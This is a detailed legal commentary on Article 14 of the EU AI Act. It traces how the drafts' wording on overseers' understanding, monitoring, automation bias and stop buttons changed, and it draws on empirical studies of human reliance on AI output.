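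Nobody can approve a hundred corrections a second. Griesel and Matschak doubt that humans are better than AI at tasks that demand great precision or leave little time, and this task does both. A cut in bone is also irreversible, so useful oversight has to take place before and during the cut. The provider could build in a boundary the cutter cannot cross, a live display of the cut against the plan, and a pedal that pauses the arm. It could tell the hospital to have the surgeon check the plan against the scan before starting and keep a team ready to finish by hand. Because paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", the surgeon needs to be able to interpret a deviation from the plan, but not every correction.

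The recruitment filter from the earlier example scores 300 applicants and rejects 280. The main risk is discrimination, which is hard to see in any single file. If the tool sends the rejections itself, its autonomy is high. The context also allows more time for review, since a rejection letter can wait a day, while a surgeon may have only seconds. All three criteria therefore favour more checking by people than in the operating theatre, where physical limits on the arm provide much of the protection.

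The provider might build in an explanation for each score and a queue that holds rejections for a day. It might also tell the employer to read a random 28 of the 280 rejected applications without seeing the scores, which would take 84 minutes at three minutes each. If the tool has wrongly rejected ten people, the sample will contain one of them on average, and about one time in three it will contain none. Reading all 280 would take 14 hours and give the recruiter a chance to catch every mistake. The criteria in paragraph 3 support some oversight, but the provider cannot use them to decide whether the recruiter should read 28 files, 100 or 280.

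The two providers also face different scrutiny. The surgical robot needs a third-party assessment before it goes on sale, so an outside body can question the manufacturer's judgement about oversight. Under Article 43 of the final Act, the recruitment provider assesses its own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to review its choice of 28 files before employers start using the tool.

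## What the overseer must understand and monitor

A recruiter who reads 28 rejected applications will catch more mistakes if they know which mistakes the tool tends to make. Paragraph 4 of Article 14 deals with this knowledge in two places. Under point (a), the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation. Under point (c), it must enable them to interpret the output correctly. Lawmakers reworded both points between 2021 and 2024:

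| Text | Understanding | Purpose of monitoring | What to consider when interpreting output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | Detect and address signs of anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance "as soon as possible" | "in particular" the system's characteristics and the available interpretation tools and methods |
| Council's text | "understand the capacities and limitations" | None stated | "for example" the available tools and methods |
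| Parliament's text | "be aware of and sufficiently understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | Same as the Commission's draft | Same as the Commission's draft |
| Final Act | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" | Detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance | "for example" the available tools and methods |

### Four standards of understanding

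The hardest case for point (a) is a neural network. It computes its output from numbers, often millions or more, which an automated training process adjusts until the results are good. Its developers don't write the rules it follows, so they can inspect every number and still be unable to explain why one applicant scored 62 and another 71. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed a recital (amendment 19) that described the problem in terms of mathematical relationships that people find hard to understand, monitor and "trace back to specific inputs".

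All four versions of point (a) concern the system's capacities and limitations, which are different from its inner workings. Article 13 of the European Commission's draft gives an idea of what these include. It required the instructions for use to describe the system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance", such as its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and its performance on the groups of people it was meant for. An overseer can learn all of this about a neural network without an explanation of any individual output.

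The word "fully" was still a problem. A provider tests a neural network on a limited number of cases, and the network may fail on a combination of inputs that nobody tried. Read strictly, the Commission's draft therefore required providers to give overseers an understanding that the providers themselves lacked, and probably no neural network could have complied. A provider could have answered that the draft required understanding only "as appropriate to the circumstances", but it would have been relying on a general qualifier to escape the plain meaning of "fully".

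The Council of the European Union removed "fully" without replacing it. Under its text, the overseer of a network that reads chest X-rays would have had to understand what the network can and cannot do, and authorities and courts would have had to decide how well. The requirement was no longer impossible to meet, but it still covered every capacity and limitation, including those that made no difference in the hospital using the network.

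Parliament's amendment 318 limited how well the overseer must understand the system ("sufficiently") and what the overseer must understand about it ("relevant"). If the developers had never tested the X-ray network on children, an overseer in a children's hospital would need to know that, but one in a clinic that treats only adults would not. The amendment also added the words "be aware of", which changed little because nobody can understand a limitation without being aware of it.

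The final Act keeps "relevant", drops "be aware of" and replaces "sufficiently" with "properly". Griesel and Matschak think the negotiators came closer to Parliament's position than to the Commission's, and call the result an appropriate compromise. They also say Parliament's version limits the necessary understanding to the "relevant parameters". Their use of "parameters" could mislead technical readers, because engineers use the word for a network's internal numbers, which neither Parliament's text nor the final Act requires overseers to understand.

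No published record explains the choice of "properly", and the Act does not define it. It may be slightly stricter than "sufficiently". An overseer with a mistaken idea of the system might still understand it sufficiently to do the daily work, but would hardly understand it properly. On this reading, the overseer of a neural network must correctly understand the limitations that matter where it is used, but does not need to know how it produces its outputs.

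### The argument over "fully"

The objection that full understanding is impossible comes mainly from legal scholars. Griesel and Matschak, citing a 2023 article by Lena Enqvist on human oversight in the Act, write that complete understanding would be hardly feasible, if at all, for partly or fully autonomous systems. They add that some systems keep learning after release, so an overseer's knowledge goes out of date, and that a complex system's reasoning has too many unusual cases for a user to reconstruct them all.

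The Commission knew about this difficulty by 2018. According to Griesel and Matschak, its AI strategy that year said that people should be able to retrace the steps of a system's decision, or at least the basis for it, and acknowledged that this would need more research into explainability. The Commission nevertheless included the word "fully" in the legal requirement it proposed in 2021.

The governments' role is less clear. Portugal commented on Article 14 at length in autumn 2021, but the Council of the European Union paper containing its comments has none on points (a) and (c). Belgium did not comment on the article in its own paper. Portugal made a related point about Article 15, which covers accuracy and robustness. It wrote that nobody can guarantee a system fully resilient to errors because "uncertainty is part of the AI system", and suggested that the law mention the importance of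 measuring that uncertainty. The same reasoning counts against a duty to understand the system fully, though Portugal did not draw that conclusion.

The deletion of "fully" fits the French Presidency's stated aim of keeping paragraph 4 from becoming excessive, but the link is an inference because neither the French nor the Czech covering note mentions the word. Parliament published amendment 318 without a justification.

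The covering notes and the Portuguese and Belgian comments contain no defence of "fully" and no warning that a weaker word would make the duty meaningless. The word is easy to defend, though, because a strict rule would push a bank that cannot understand a credit-scoring network towards a simpler model, such as a points table that a loan officer can check by hand. The final wording lets the provider keep the network and decide for itself which limitations are relevant, often without outside review before the product goes on sale.

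The weakness of this defence is that an understandable system is not necessarily safe. A points table can be easy to follow and still reject good borrowers more often than the network does. A strict rule would also have excluded accurate medical systems that doctors can use safely because they know the systems' limitations well enough. "Properly" is therefore the more workable standard, but it protects people only if providers look for limitations and disclose them.

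Parliament used a weaker word in Article 14, which lowered the degree of understanding required, but seems to have wanted to make up for this in Article 13, on transparency. Its amendment 300 would have required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for "providers and users to reasonably understand the system's functioning". This would have extended the required understanding from what a system can do to how it works. The mention of providers implies that a company might not understand its own product. Users were to know in general terms how the system worked and what data it processed, so that they could explain its decisions to the people affected.

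The final Article 13 returns to the Commission's more modest aim of enabling deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A related proposal, amendment 308, would have made providers state in the instructions how far the system can explain its decisions. The final Act softens this by requiring the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose network has no such capabilities can argue that this requirement does not apply.

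### Monitoring for faults

The second half of point (a) in the Commission's draft required overseers to be able to monitor the system well enough to detect signs of anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance and address them as soon as possible. The Council kept the duty to "duly monitor" but cut everything after it. Parliament's amendment 318 rewrote the first half of the point but left the second half as the Commission had drafted it.

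The list matters because a system can run normally and still go wrong. A recruitment tool that crashes has a dysfunction, while one that runs smoothly but begins to reject nearly everyone from one university shows unexpected performance. Under the Council's text, a provider could have argued that monitoring required only a screen showing whether the software was running.

There is no record of why the Council made the cut. It may have considered the words redundant, since users had a separate duty under Article 29 to monitor the system, and the Council rewrote Article 12 so that the system's logs would support that monitoring. If so, the reasoning was incomplete, because Article 29 required users to watch for problems, while Article 14 required providers to build systems in which a person could see them. Logs help to reconstruct a fault, but an overseer also needs to notice that there is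 a fault to investigate.

The final Act restores the list in altered form. Overseers must be able to monitor the system's operation, "including in view of detecting and addressing" the same three kinds of problem. The final text drops the words "signs of" and "as soon as possible". "Signs of" had covered warnings that appear before anyone has confirmed a fault, such as a rising number of outputs that staff override, and "as soon as possible" had called for a quick response. The practical loss is probably small, because a provider that designed for slow detection would still struggle to meet the article's general aim of minimising risk.

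An overseer can do much of this monitoring without understanding how a neural network works. Suppose a hospital's network reads 1,000 chest X-rays a week and usually flags about 80 as suspicious. The hospital installs a new scanner, and the next week the network flags 200. The overseer can see that something has changed, stop relying on the network and call the provider without knowing which internal numbers are responsible.

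Other faults don't show up in the totals. If the network begins to clear ten sick patients a week and flag ten healthy ones in their place, it still flags 80. A chart of weekly totals, which would satisfy the wording for the first fault, would not reveal this one. The overseer would discover it only by comparing the network's outputs with later diagnoses or by having a doctor reread some of the scans. The provider therefore has to consider which faults are likely and what information would reveal them.

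### Interpreting the output

Monitoring mostly concerns a system's behaviour over time, but point (c) also matters for individual results. The Commission's draft required overseers to be able to interpret output correctly, with particular regard to the system's characteristics and to any available interpretation tools and methods. The Council removed the reference to characteristics and mentioned the tools and methods only as an example. Parliament's mandate left the Commission's wording unchanged. The negotiators adopted the Council's version, again without publishing a reason.

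To see what the characteristics add, suppose a recruitment tool gives an applicant a score of 80. The score could mean that the applicant has an estimated 80% chance of succeeding in the job, or that the applicant ranks above 80% of the others. If all the applicants are weak, an employer who mistakes the rank for a probability could hire someone unsuitable. A chart showing that work experience raised the score and a career gap lowered it would not tell the employer which kind of score the system produces.

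The deletion does not free the provider from explaining this. The final text still requires that overseers can interpret the output "correctly", a word that appears in every draft, and "for example" allows for other considerations. Point (a) may also cover part of what was deleted. The change does give providers more choice of method, because they no longer have to take interpretation tools into account in every case and could rely on clear instructions or a simpler display instead.

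Griesel and Matschak note that the text refers to tools "available" without saying whether they must be up to date. They doubt that the legislature wanted outdated technology to suffice, but concede that the wording may cover an old method that still produces correct interpretations. They also think that an explanation only a machine can read would probably not be enough. Parliament's amendment 300 would have settled whether the tools must be up to date through Article 13, by requiring providers to use all technical means available under the "generally acknowledged state of art" to make output interpretable. That sentence is not in the final Act.

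### Whether explanations help people find errors

The tools lawmakers had in mind belong largely to a field called explainable AI. Griesel and Matschak describe a common technique, which fits a simple, human-readable model to the outputs of an opaque one. Global explanations, which describe how the system decides in general, are useful mainly to developers. An overseer needs something closer to a local explanation, which describes what led to a particular output.

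The simple model can misrepresent the network it imitates. It might attribute a loan refusal to low income when the network reacted to a combination of postcode and age. Griesel and Matschak call the result "ersatz understanding", a term they take from a 2021 article in *Science* by Boris Babic and colleagues. The user feels better informed, but what they have learned does not match how the system works. An overseer in that position does not properly understand the system and may trust it more than before.

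Even an accurate explanation can fail to help. Griesel and Matschak cite an experiment by Andreas Fügener and colleagues in which explanations made people's decisions less accurate. They also cite *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its price and others saw only the result. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, but its predictions were the same in every version.

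Participants who could see the two-feature model's calculation were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely when it was right. When it made a large mistake, they were worse at noticing and correcting it than participants who saw only the price. The researchers suspected that participants studying the formula were overloaded with information and paid less attention to what was odd about the apartment. The model was far simpler than a neural network, and its explanation was exact, so an imprecise explanation did not cause the participants' poorer performance.

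The participants were not professionals and had little at stake. A randomised study of 457 American clinicians, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023, is closer to the situations Article 14 covers. The clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. About half saw an AI model's predictions, and the other half also saw images marking the areas of the X-ray that influenced it. For some cases, the researchers used models they had deliberately biased to base the diagnosis on an irrelevant feature, such as the patient's age.

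| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Normal model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Normal model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The last two rows matter most for oversight. The explanations should have revealed that the biased models were relying on the wrong features, yet they recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians had relevant training and an interpretation tool, but the biased models still misled them. A provider that adds such explanations to its product cannot assume that overseers will interpret the output correctly, as point (c) requires.

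Explanations do help people reject an AI's wrong answers under some conditions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI's help. How often people accepted wrong answers depended partly on how hard the task was and how much effort the explanation took to use. They accepted fewer when the maze was difficult and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check.

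An overseer can check a suggested path through a maze by tracing it to see whether it hits a wall. A coloured patch on an X-ray can't be checked this way, because the doctor still has to decide whether the lung is diseased. If a recruitment tool shows that it lowered a candidate's score for a two-year gap in employment, the recruiter can look up the gap in the application. If the gap was parental leave, the recruiter can correct the score without knowing anything else about how the tool works.

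## Warning overseers about automation bias

A recruiter who could check a career gap in two minutes may still not do it, especially if the tool's last 50 scores all looked sensible. Point (b) of paragraph 4 addresses this tendency, called automation bias, by requiring the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Lawmakers changed little in this point between 2021 and 2024, and they did not specify how much a provider has to do. Experiments have had mixed results on whether knowing about the bias protects people from it.

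### Errors of commission and omission

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research on how people use automated aids in aviation. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. For example, a system that reads a hospital's X-rays marks a harmless shadow as a tumour, and the doctor orders a biopsy that the image does not justify. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, the system fails to flag a small tumour, and a doctor who would have spotted it without the system only glances at the scan and misses it.

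Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that told them when to act and others with only the gauges. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in 65% of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

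Professional experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of scans when the suggestion was right and for 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

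Point (b) clearly covers errors of commission, since it refers to relying on "the output". It probably covers most errors of omission too, because an unmarked scan is also an output, which effectively means "nothing found". If the network stops analysing scans and nobody notices, the failure fits better under point (a), on monitoring.

### The source of the term in the Commission's draft

The Commission did not explain why it put "automation bias", a term from psychology, into a law on product requirements. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, searched the legislative history for a reason and found very little. The draft's explanatory memorandum and recitals 40 and 44 discuss bias in AI systems, but not people's tendency to trust a machine too much.

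The closest earlier wording is in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a voluntary questionnaire for organisations that build or use AI. In its questions on human agency, the group asked whether a system could make end-users over-reliant, and whether the organisation had procedures "to avoid that end-users over-rely on the AI system". It also asked whether overseers had received specific training. The group did not use the term "automation bias" in these questions, so the Commission may have taken the concern, but not the term, from the list.

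The group's question also set a higher standard than the Commission's later rule. To answer yes, an organisation needed procedures to prevent over-reliance. Point (b) only requires a provider to enable overseers to be aware of over-reliance, which is at most one way of preventing it.

Laux and Ruschemeier quote a fuller discussion from Parliament but give no date for it, so it can't be used to establish where the Commission found the term. In that passage, Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and that putting a human in the loop is not always a feasible remedy. It called for safety by design and for oversight based on appropriate training. Recital 73 of the final Act, on human oversight, does not mention automation bias.

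### The emphasis on recommendations

Under point (b) of the European Commission's draft, overseers were to remain aware of automation bias. The end of the point stressed that this applied "in particular" where a system provides information or recommendations for decisions that people take. The emphasis covers a credit-scoring tool that advises a loan officer, but not a component that steers a machine by itself.

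The Council of the European Union left this emphasis out of its December 2022 text, ending the point after the words "automation bias". France may have deleted it in January 2022, though the evidence is weak. The plain-text copy of the French draft still includes the phrase, but "high risk" is unhyphenated, as in several other passages that France struck out. Neither the French nor the Czech covering note gives a reason for the deletion.

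Parliament did not amend point (b), so its mandate kept the Commission's wording, including its emphasis. The negotiators restored that emphasis in the final Act, but no published record explains why. Returning to the wording shared by Parliament's mandate and the Commission's draft may have been the easiest course, but this is an inference.

The duty applied to every high-risk system in all four texts, and the words "in particular" do not limit it. The Council's shorter version made some sense, because a person who supervises a largely automatic machine can also become inattentive. The students in the flight simulation missed events because of such inattention.

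There is still a good argument for singling out recommendations, because Laux and Ruschemeier regard automation bias as especially influential where the law relies on a human decision but a machine in fact makes it. The emphasis could also affect how much a provider must do, since paragraph 4 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". For example, the provider of a tool that recommends which benefit claims to refuse would struggle to argue that automation bias matters little for its product.

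### Amendment 334

Parliament also proposed adding a duty to Article 16, which lists the obligations of providers. Under Amendment 334, providers would have had to ensure that overseers are "specifically made aware of the risk of automation or confirmation bias".

The amendment went beyond point (b), which requires the provider only to deliver a system that makes awareness of automation bias possible. The provider would have had to make sure that each overseer was told about it. The amendment also added confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. For example, a recruiter who doubts that older applicants can learn new software may accept a low score for a 58-year-old at once but look for a mistake in a high one.

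Some evidence suggests that such selective trust is a separate problem. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people in the Netherlands respond to advice from an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert. But in an experiment with 904 people, they were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned. A warning about trusting machines too much would not have addressed that tendency.

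The problem with the amendment was that it made the provider responsible for warning overseers. A company that sells a recruitment tool to 400 employers does not employ their recruiters and usually does not know their names. It cannot call them in for training, and it will not know when a temporary worker replaces one of them. It can put a warning on the log-in screen and a chapter in the instructions, but it cannot ensure that anyone takes them in. The employer can train its own staff, keep track of who is using the tool, and check that they understand the warning.

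The European Parliament may have intended providers and deployers to share responsibility, since its Amendment 331 changed the title of Article 16 to cover "providers and deployers". But Parliament left the article's opening words, "Providers of high-risk AI systems shall", unchanged, so the new duty to warn overseers fell on providers alone.

The final Article 16 has no such point, and automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. The negotiators published no reason for dropping the amendment. They may have thought it redundant given point (b), or impossible for a provider to carry out.

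### Whether awareness helps

Point (b) is based on the assumption that people who know about automation bias will be less prone to it. The evidence partly supports this.

The closest test of a simple warning is a recruitment experiment, *Check the box!* (2023), by Cordula Kupfer and colleagues. Participants preselected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. One group received general information about the system, another learned that the system could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who had been told about errors checked the underlying information more thoroughly, but those reminded of their responsibility did not. Across the experiment, people who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. A specific warning can therefore make a recruiter check more thoroughly within a single session, but the experiment did not test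 whether the effect lasts through months of routine work.

In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka and colleagues trained some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the system, but not errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. A warning therefore seems to work better against errors of commission. This is plausible, because a wrong instruction gives a sceptical person something to check. When the system gives no alert, the person has to keep searching without a prompt, which is tiring even for someone who knows about the bias.

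More extensive training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. Half the doctors were offered only sound recommendations, while the other half were offered recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

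These doctors knew more about AI's weaknesses than most overseers will, and consulting the chatbot was optional, so the trial is good evidence that awareness isn't enough to prevent automation bias. But it had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show how much worse they would have done, or that awareness is useless.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a more hopeful result when they repeated their experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. The preference for advice that matched stereotypes had disappeared. They suggested that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm. If so, awareness did help, but it came from a national scandal rather than written guidance.

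Changing the interface may do more than telling people about the bias. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several interface designs with 199 participants. Participants replaced an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a provider that uses them risks losing customers to a more pleasant product.

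Warnings can also make people distrust a system that is right. Suppose a tool rejects 100 applicants, ten of them wrongly. A recruiter who accepts every rejection makes ten mistakes. After a general warning, the recruiter overturns one rejection in five but is no better at telling which ones are wrong. On average, that reverses two wrong rejections and 18 correct ones, so the total rises from ten mistakes to 26. The recruiter needs to know where the tool tends to fail, such as in its treatment of career gaps.

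### What the clause obliges providers to do

Read narrowly, point (b) only requires the provider to state in the instructions that people tend to over-rely on automated output. Overseers who read this would then count as "enabled" to remain aware of the tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will adopt this reading. To their knowledge, no earlier provision of EU law names a cognitive bias, so there is no established practice against which to correct it.

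Some argue for a stricter reading of Article 14, under which the provider must take measures that actually make automation bias less likely. They reason that the article requires that people can oversee a system effectively, and that a measure nobody has tested for its effect cannot meet that standard. Recital 73 gives this reading some support. It calls for mechanisms, where appropriate, that "guide and inform" the overseer on whether, when and how to intervene, and a general notice in a manual hardly does that.

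The wording of point (b) is an obstacle to Laux and Ruschemeier's argument. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of over-reliance, but not that systems minimise it. Several of the most promising interface changes, such as hiding the score until the recruiter has formed a view, reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge this and criticise the Act for limiting itself to awareness. A provider could still justify such a design under paragraph 1, which concerns effective oversight in general.

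The stricter reading also has the problem that undermined amendment 334. The provider controls only some of the many causes that psychologists have linked to automation bias. The table groups the causes that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss by who can most easily change them.

| Cause of automation bias | Who can most easily change it |
|---|---|
| Design of the interface and presentation of the output | Provider |
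| Content of the instructions | Provider |
| Workload and working environment | Deployer |
| Training of the overseer | Mainly the deployer |
| Whether the overseer has to answer for the result | Deployer |
| Tiredness and conscientiousness | Deployer, in part, through shifts and selection of staff |

Point (b) is addressed to the provider, but the bias occurs when the deployer uses the system. Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap through Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support. They think it plausible that this includes making overseers aware of automation bias, although the article does not mention the bias.

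Enforcement would be difficult under either reading. In principle, a provider that breaches Article 14 faces a substantial fine. But an authority usually cannot show from one decision that overseers were biased, because a careful person can also agree with a wrong output. It would need many decisions, or an experiment that recreates the working conditions, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be too expensive in most cases. They consider expert testimony the most practical route. For instance, an expert might find from the time stamps in the system's logs that a recruiter approved 280 rejections in 12 minutes.

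Even then, it may be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research on hiring. A provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool proposes interviews for four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed the provider's 80% threshold. An overseer who accepts the list could be showing automation bias or sensibly judging that a difference of one person proves nothing.

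The clause does not apply to some systems. A tool that flags where a teacher's marks deviate from their earlier pattern can fall outside the high-risk class, provided it is not meant to replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review. Yet a teacher who trusts the tool too much may change a fair mark because the tool flagged it. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to consider point (b) before claiming this exemption.

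For systems that remain in the class, they propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The requirement would then also cover confirmation bias and excessive distrust, and it would change as the evidence does. But providers would have to keep up with a field in which researchers still disagree about causes and remedies.

### Green's objection and a reply

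In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green objects to the whole approach of requiring human oversight. He examined 41 policies that prescribe it for government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting a questionable tool by saying that a human will check it, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the human when the check fails.

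Point (b) is open to this criticism. By including it, lawmakers acknowledged that overseers tend to trust the machine too much, and their remedy was to warn overseers of this tendency. If a benefits officer then approves a wrongful refusal, the warning makes it easier to hold the officer responsible and harder to ask why the agency bought the tool.

Green would shift the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan democratically before the agency could go ahead.

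The best reply is that the Act has other safeguards besides oversight. A company cannot lawfully sell a credit-scoring tool trained on unsuitable data just because a loan officer is supposed to catch the errors. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) take a similar middle position in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*. They accept that human intervention is "not a panacea" but want regulation to integrate it better. Removing the overseer would also leave nobody to stop a system when the other safeguards fail.

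This reply is persuasive only if someone checks whether the oversight works, and Green's proposal and the stricter reading of point (b) are similar on this point. A provider could test the oversight before selling its tool. For example, it could plant 20 wrong scores among 200 applications, ask recruiters to review them under realistic time pressure, and count how many of the 20 they accept with different versions of the interface. The Act doesn't expressly require such a test. Providers of recruitment tools assess their own compliance, so a provider can decide that a paragraph in the manual is enough, and that decision stands unless an authority later challenges it.

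## The stop button and the safe state

Points (d) and (e) of paragraph 4 set out what an overseer can do after noticing a fault. Point (d) covers declining to use the system and disregarding, overriding or reversing its output, while point (e) covers intervening in its operation or stopping it. Lawmakers barely changed point (d) but argued more over point (e), because stopping a machine can be more dangerous than letting it run.

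### Correcting an output and stopping a system

Point (d) covers a system's results, and point (e) the system itself. Suppose the recruitment tool from the earlier examples is sending its 280 rejections overnight. After 100 have gone out, a recruiter sees that the tool has marked down everyone with a foreign degree. Pressing "stop" holds back the other 180 letters, but the recruiter still has to reverse the first 100 rejections under point (d). Overriding alone would not have been enough either, because the recruiter would have had to correct files faster than the tool sent letters.

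The verbs in point (d) also differ in meaning. A recruiter who disregards a score judges the application without it, and one who overrides it replaces it with their own decision. Reversing means undoing something that has already taken effect, such as by withdrawing a rejection. This is not always possible, for example after a doctor has given a dose of insulin.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), distinguishes less sharply between the two points. In its non-binding guide to Article 14, it describes point (e) as a further specification of point (d) and recommends the same measure for both, deciding how closely a person takes part in the system's decisions. This suits the guide's two examples, an insulin pump and a tool for granting social aid, because a doctor or an official validates each proposal before it takes effect. It is less suitable for a tool that acts on its own, because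 someone who can correct one result may still be unable to prevent the next.

The wording of point (d) is nearly identical in all four texts. Parliament amended points (a) and (e) of the list in paragraph 4 but none of the points between them, and the final Act makes only small grammatical changes. Griesel and Matschak find part of point (d) in the expert group's human-in-command model, under which people decide when and how to use a system. They also cite Gabriele Mazzini and Salvatore Scalzo, who compared point (d) with Article 22 of the GDPR and argued that oversight must be meaningful and not a token gesture. On that view, an override button that works but opens a three-page justification form each time would arguably be inadequate.

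### The origin of the button

The stop button predates the Commission's draft. The High-Level Expert Group on AI ended its 2019 guidelines with a trial list of questions for developers. The group asked whether they had provided a stop button or procedure to "safely abort an operation" where needed. It then asked whether the procedure would abort the whole process, abort part of it or hand control to a person. The group kept the first question in its revised list of July 2020. The White Paper, published between the two lists, gave a driverless car's stop button as an example of oversight.

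In April 2021 the Commission proposed that overseers should be able to intervene while a high-risk system is running, or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The Commission did not name a source for this wording, but it probably came from the expert group's lists, which also pair a button with a procedure. The Commission left out the word "safely", so the proposal did not indicate what should happen after someone presses the button.

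The Commission may have thought the word unnecessary, because paragraph 2 already made reducing risk the purpose of oversight. Its draft of Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, also mentioned "backup or fail-safe plans", but only as one way of making a system robust. The Commission did not connect these plans to the stop button.

The driverless car, an example used in the White Paper, now falls largely outside Article 14. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Act has limited direct application to motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail, and relies on the laws of those sectors to incorporate its AI requirements. Medical devices, the main example in the argument over the stop button, are subject to the full set of high-risk requirements.

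### The objection to an abrupt stop

Engineers have long fitted emergency stop buttons to machinery such as saws and presses, where cutting the power usually removes the danger. But cutting the power to a machine that is keeping someone alive, or monitoring them for signs that they are dying, can put them in danger.

Griesel and Matschak collect criticism of the Commission's wording from German legal journals. They cite David Bomhard and Marieke Merkle (2021) for the criticisms that the wording was imprecise and that some applications needed a more differentiated solution. They also cite Philipp Roos and Caspar Alexander Weitz (2021) on the imprecision. They take an example from Ulrich Gassner's article on the oversight of intelligent medical devices (2023): switching off a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation could be fatal.

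A second objection is that an overseer who steps in may do harm even when the machine responds safely. This could happen if Griesel and Matschak are right to doubt that people outperform AI at tasks that require precision or speed.

The two objections call for different remedies. An engineer can make a halt safer by changing what the system does after someone presses the stop button, but that does not help if the danger comes from a person taking over a task the machine does better.

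Griesel and Matschak present Parliament's amendment as a consequence of this criticism. That is possible, since all three articles came out before June 2023, but Parliament published the amendment without a justification. Its members could also have heard the same point from hospitals or manufacturers, or found the word "safely" in the expert group's lists.

### Parliament's two additions

In amendment 319, the European Parliament kept the Commission's button and added a condition and an exception. The negotiators accepted only the condition.

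| Text | Means of stopping | Condition | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft | "Stop" button or a similar procedure | None | None |
| Council's text | Same | None | None |
| Parliament's text | Same | The system can "come to a halt in a safe state" | Where human interference "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance" |
| Final Act | Same | Same as Parliament's text | None |

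The Act does not define "safe state". Engineers use the term for a condition in which a system poses no unacceptable risk. A saw is in a safe state when it has stopped. For other machines, the safe state may be a simpler mode in which basic functions continue but the AI component no longer controls anything.

Griesel and Matschak describe the condition as limiting the stop requirement, and in one respect it does, because the provider need not build a button that cuts everything off at once. But the condition also requires the provider to establish which state is safe and make sure the system can reach it.

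They also suggest that oversight logically ends when someone stops the system, because nothing is left to oversee and the remaining task is to analyse the error from the logs. This is true of a recruitment tool, but a person still has to watch a medical device that falls back to a simpler mode.

The exception was harder to interpret because "human interference" could have meant only pressing the button or any lesser intervention as well. Griesel and Matschak read the exception as qualifying the halt, but the broader reading fits the words at least as well.

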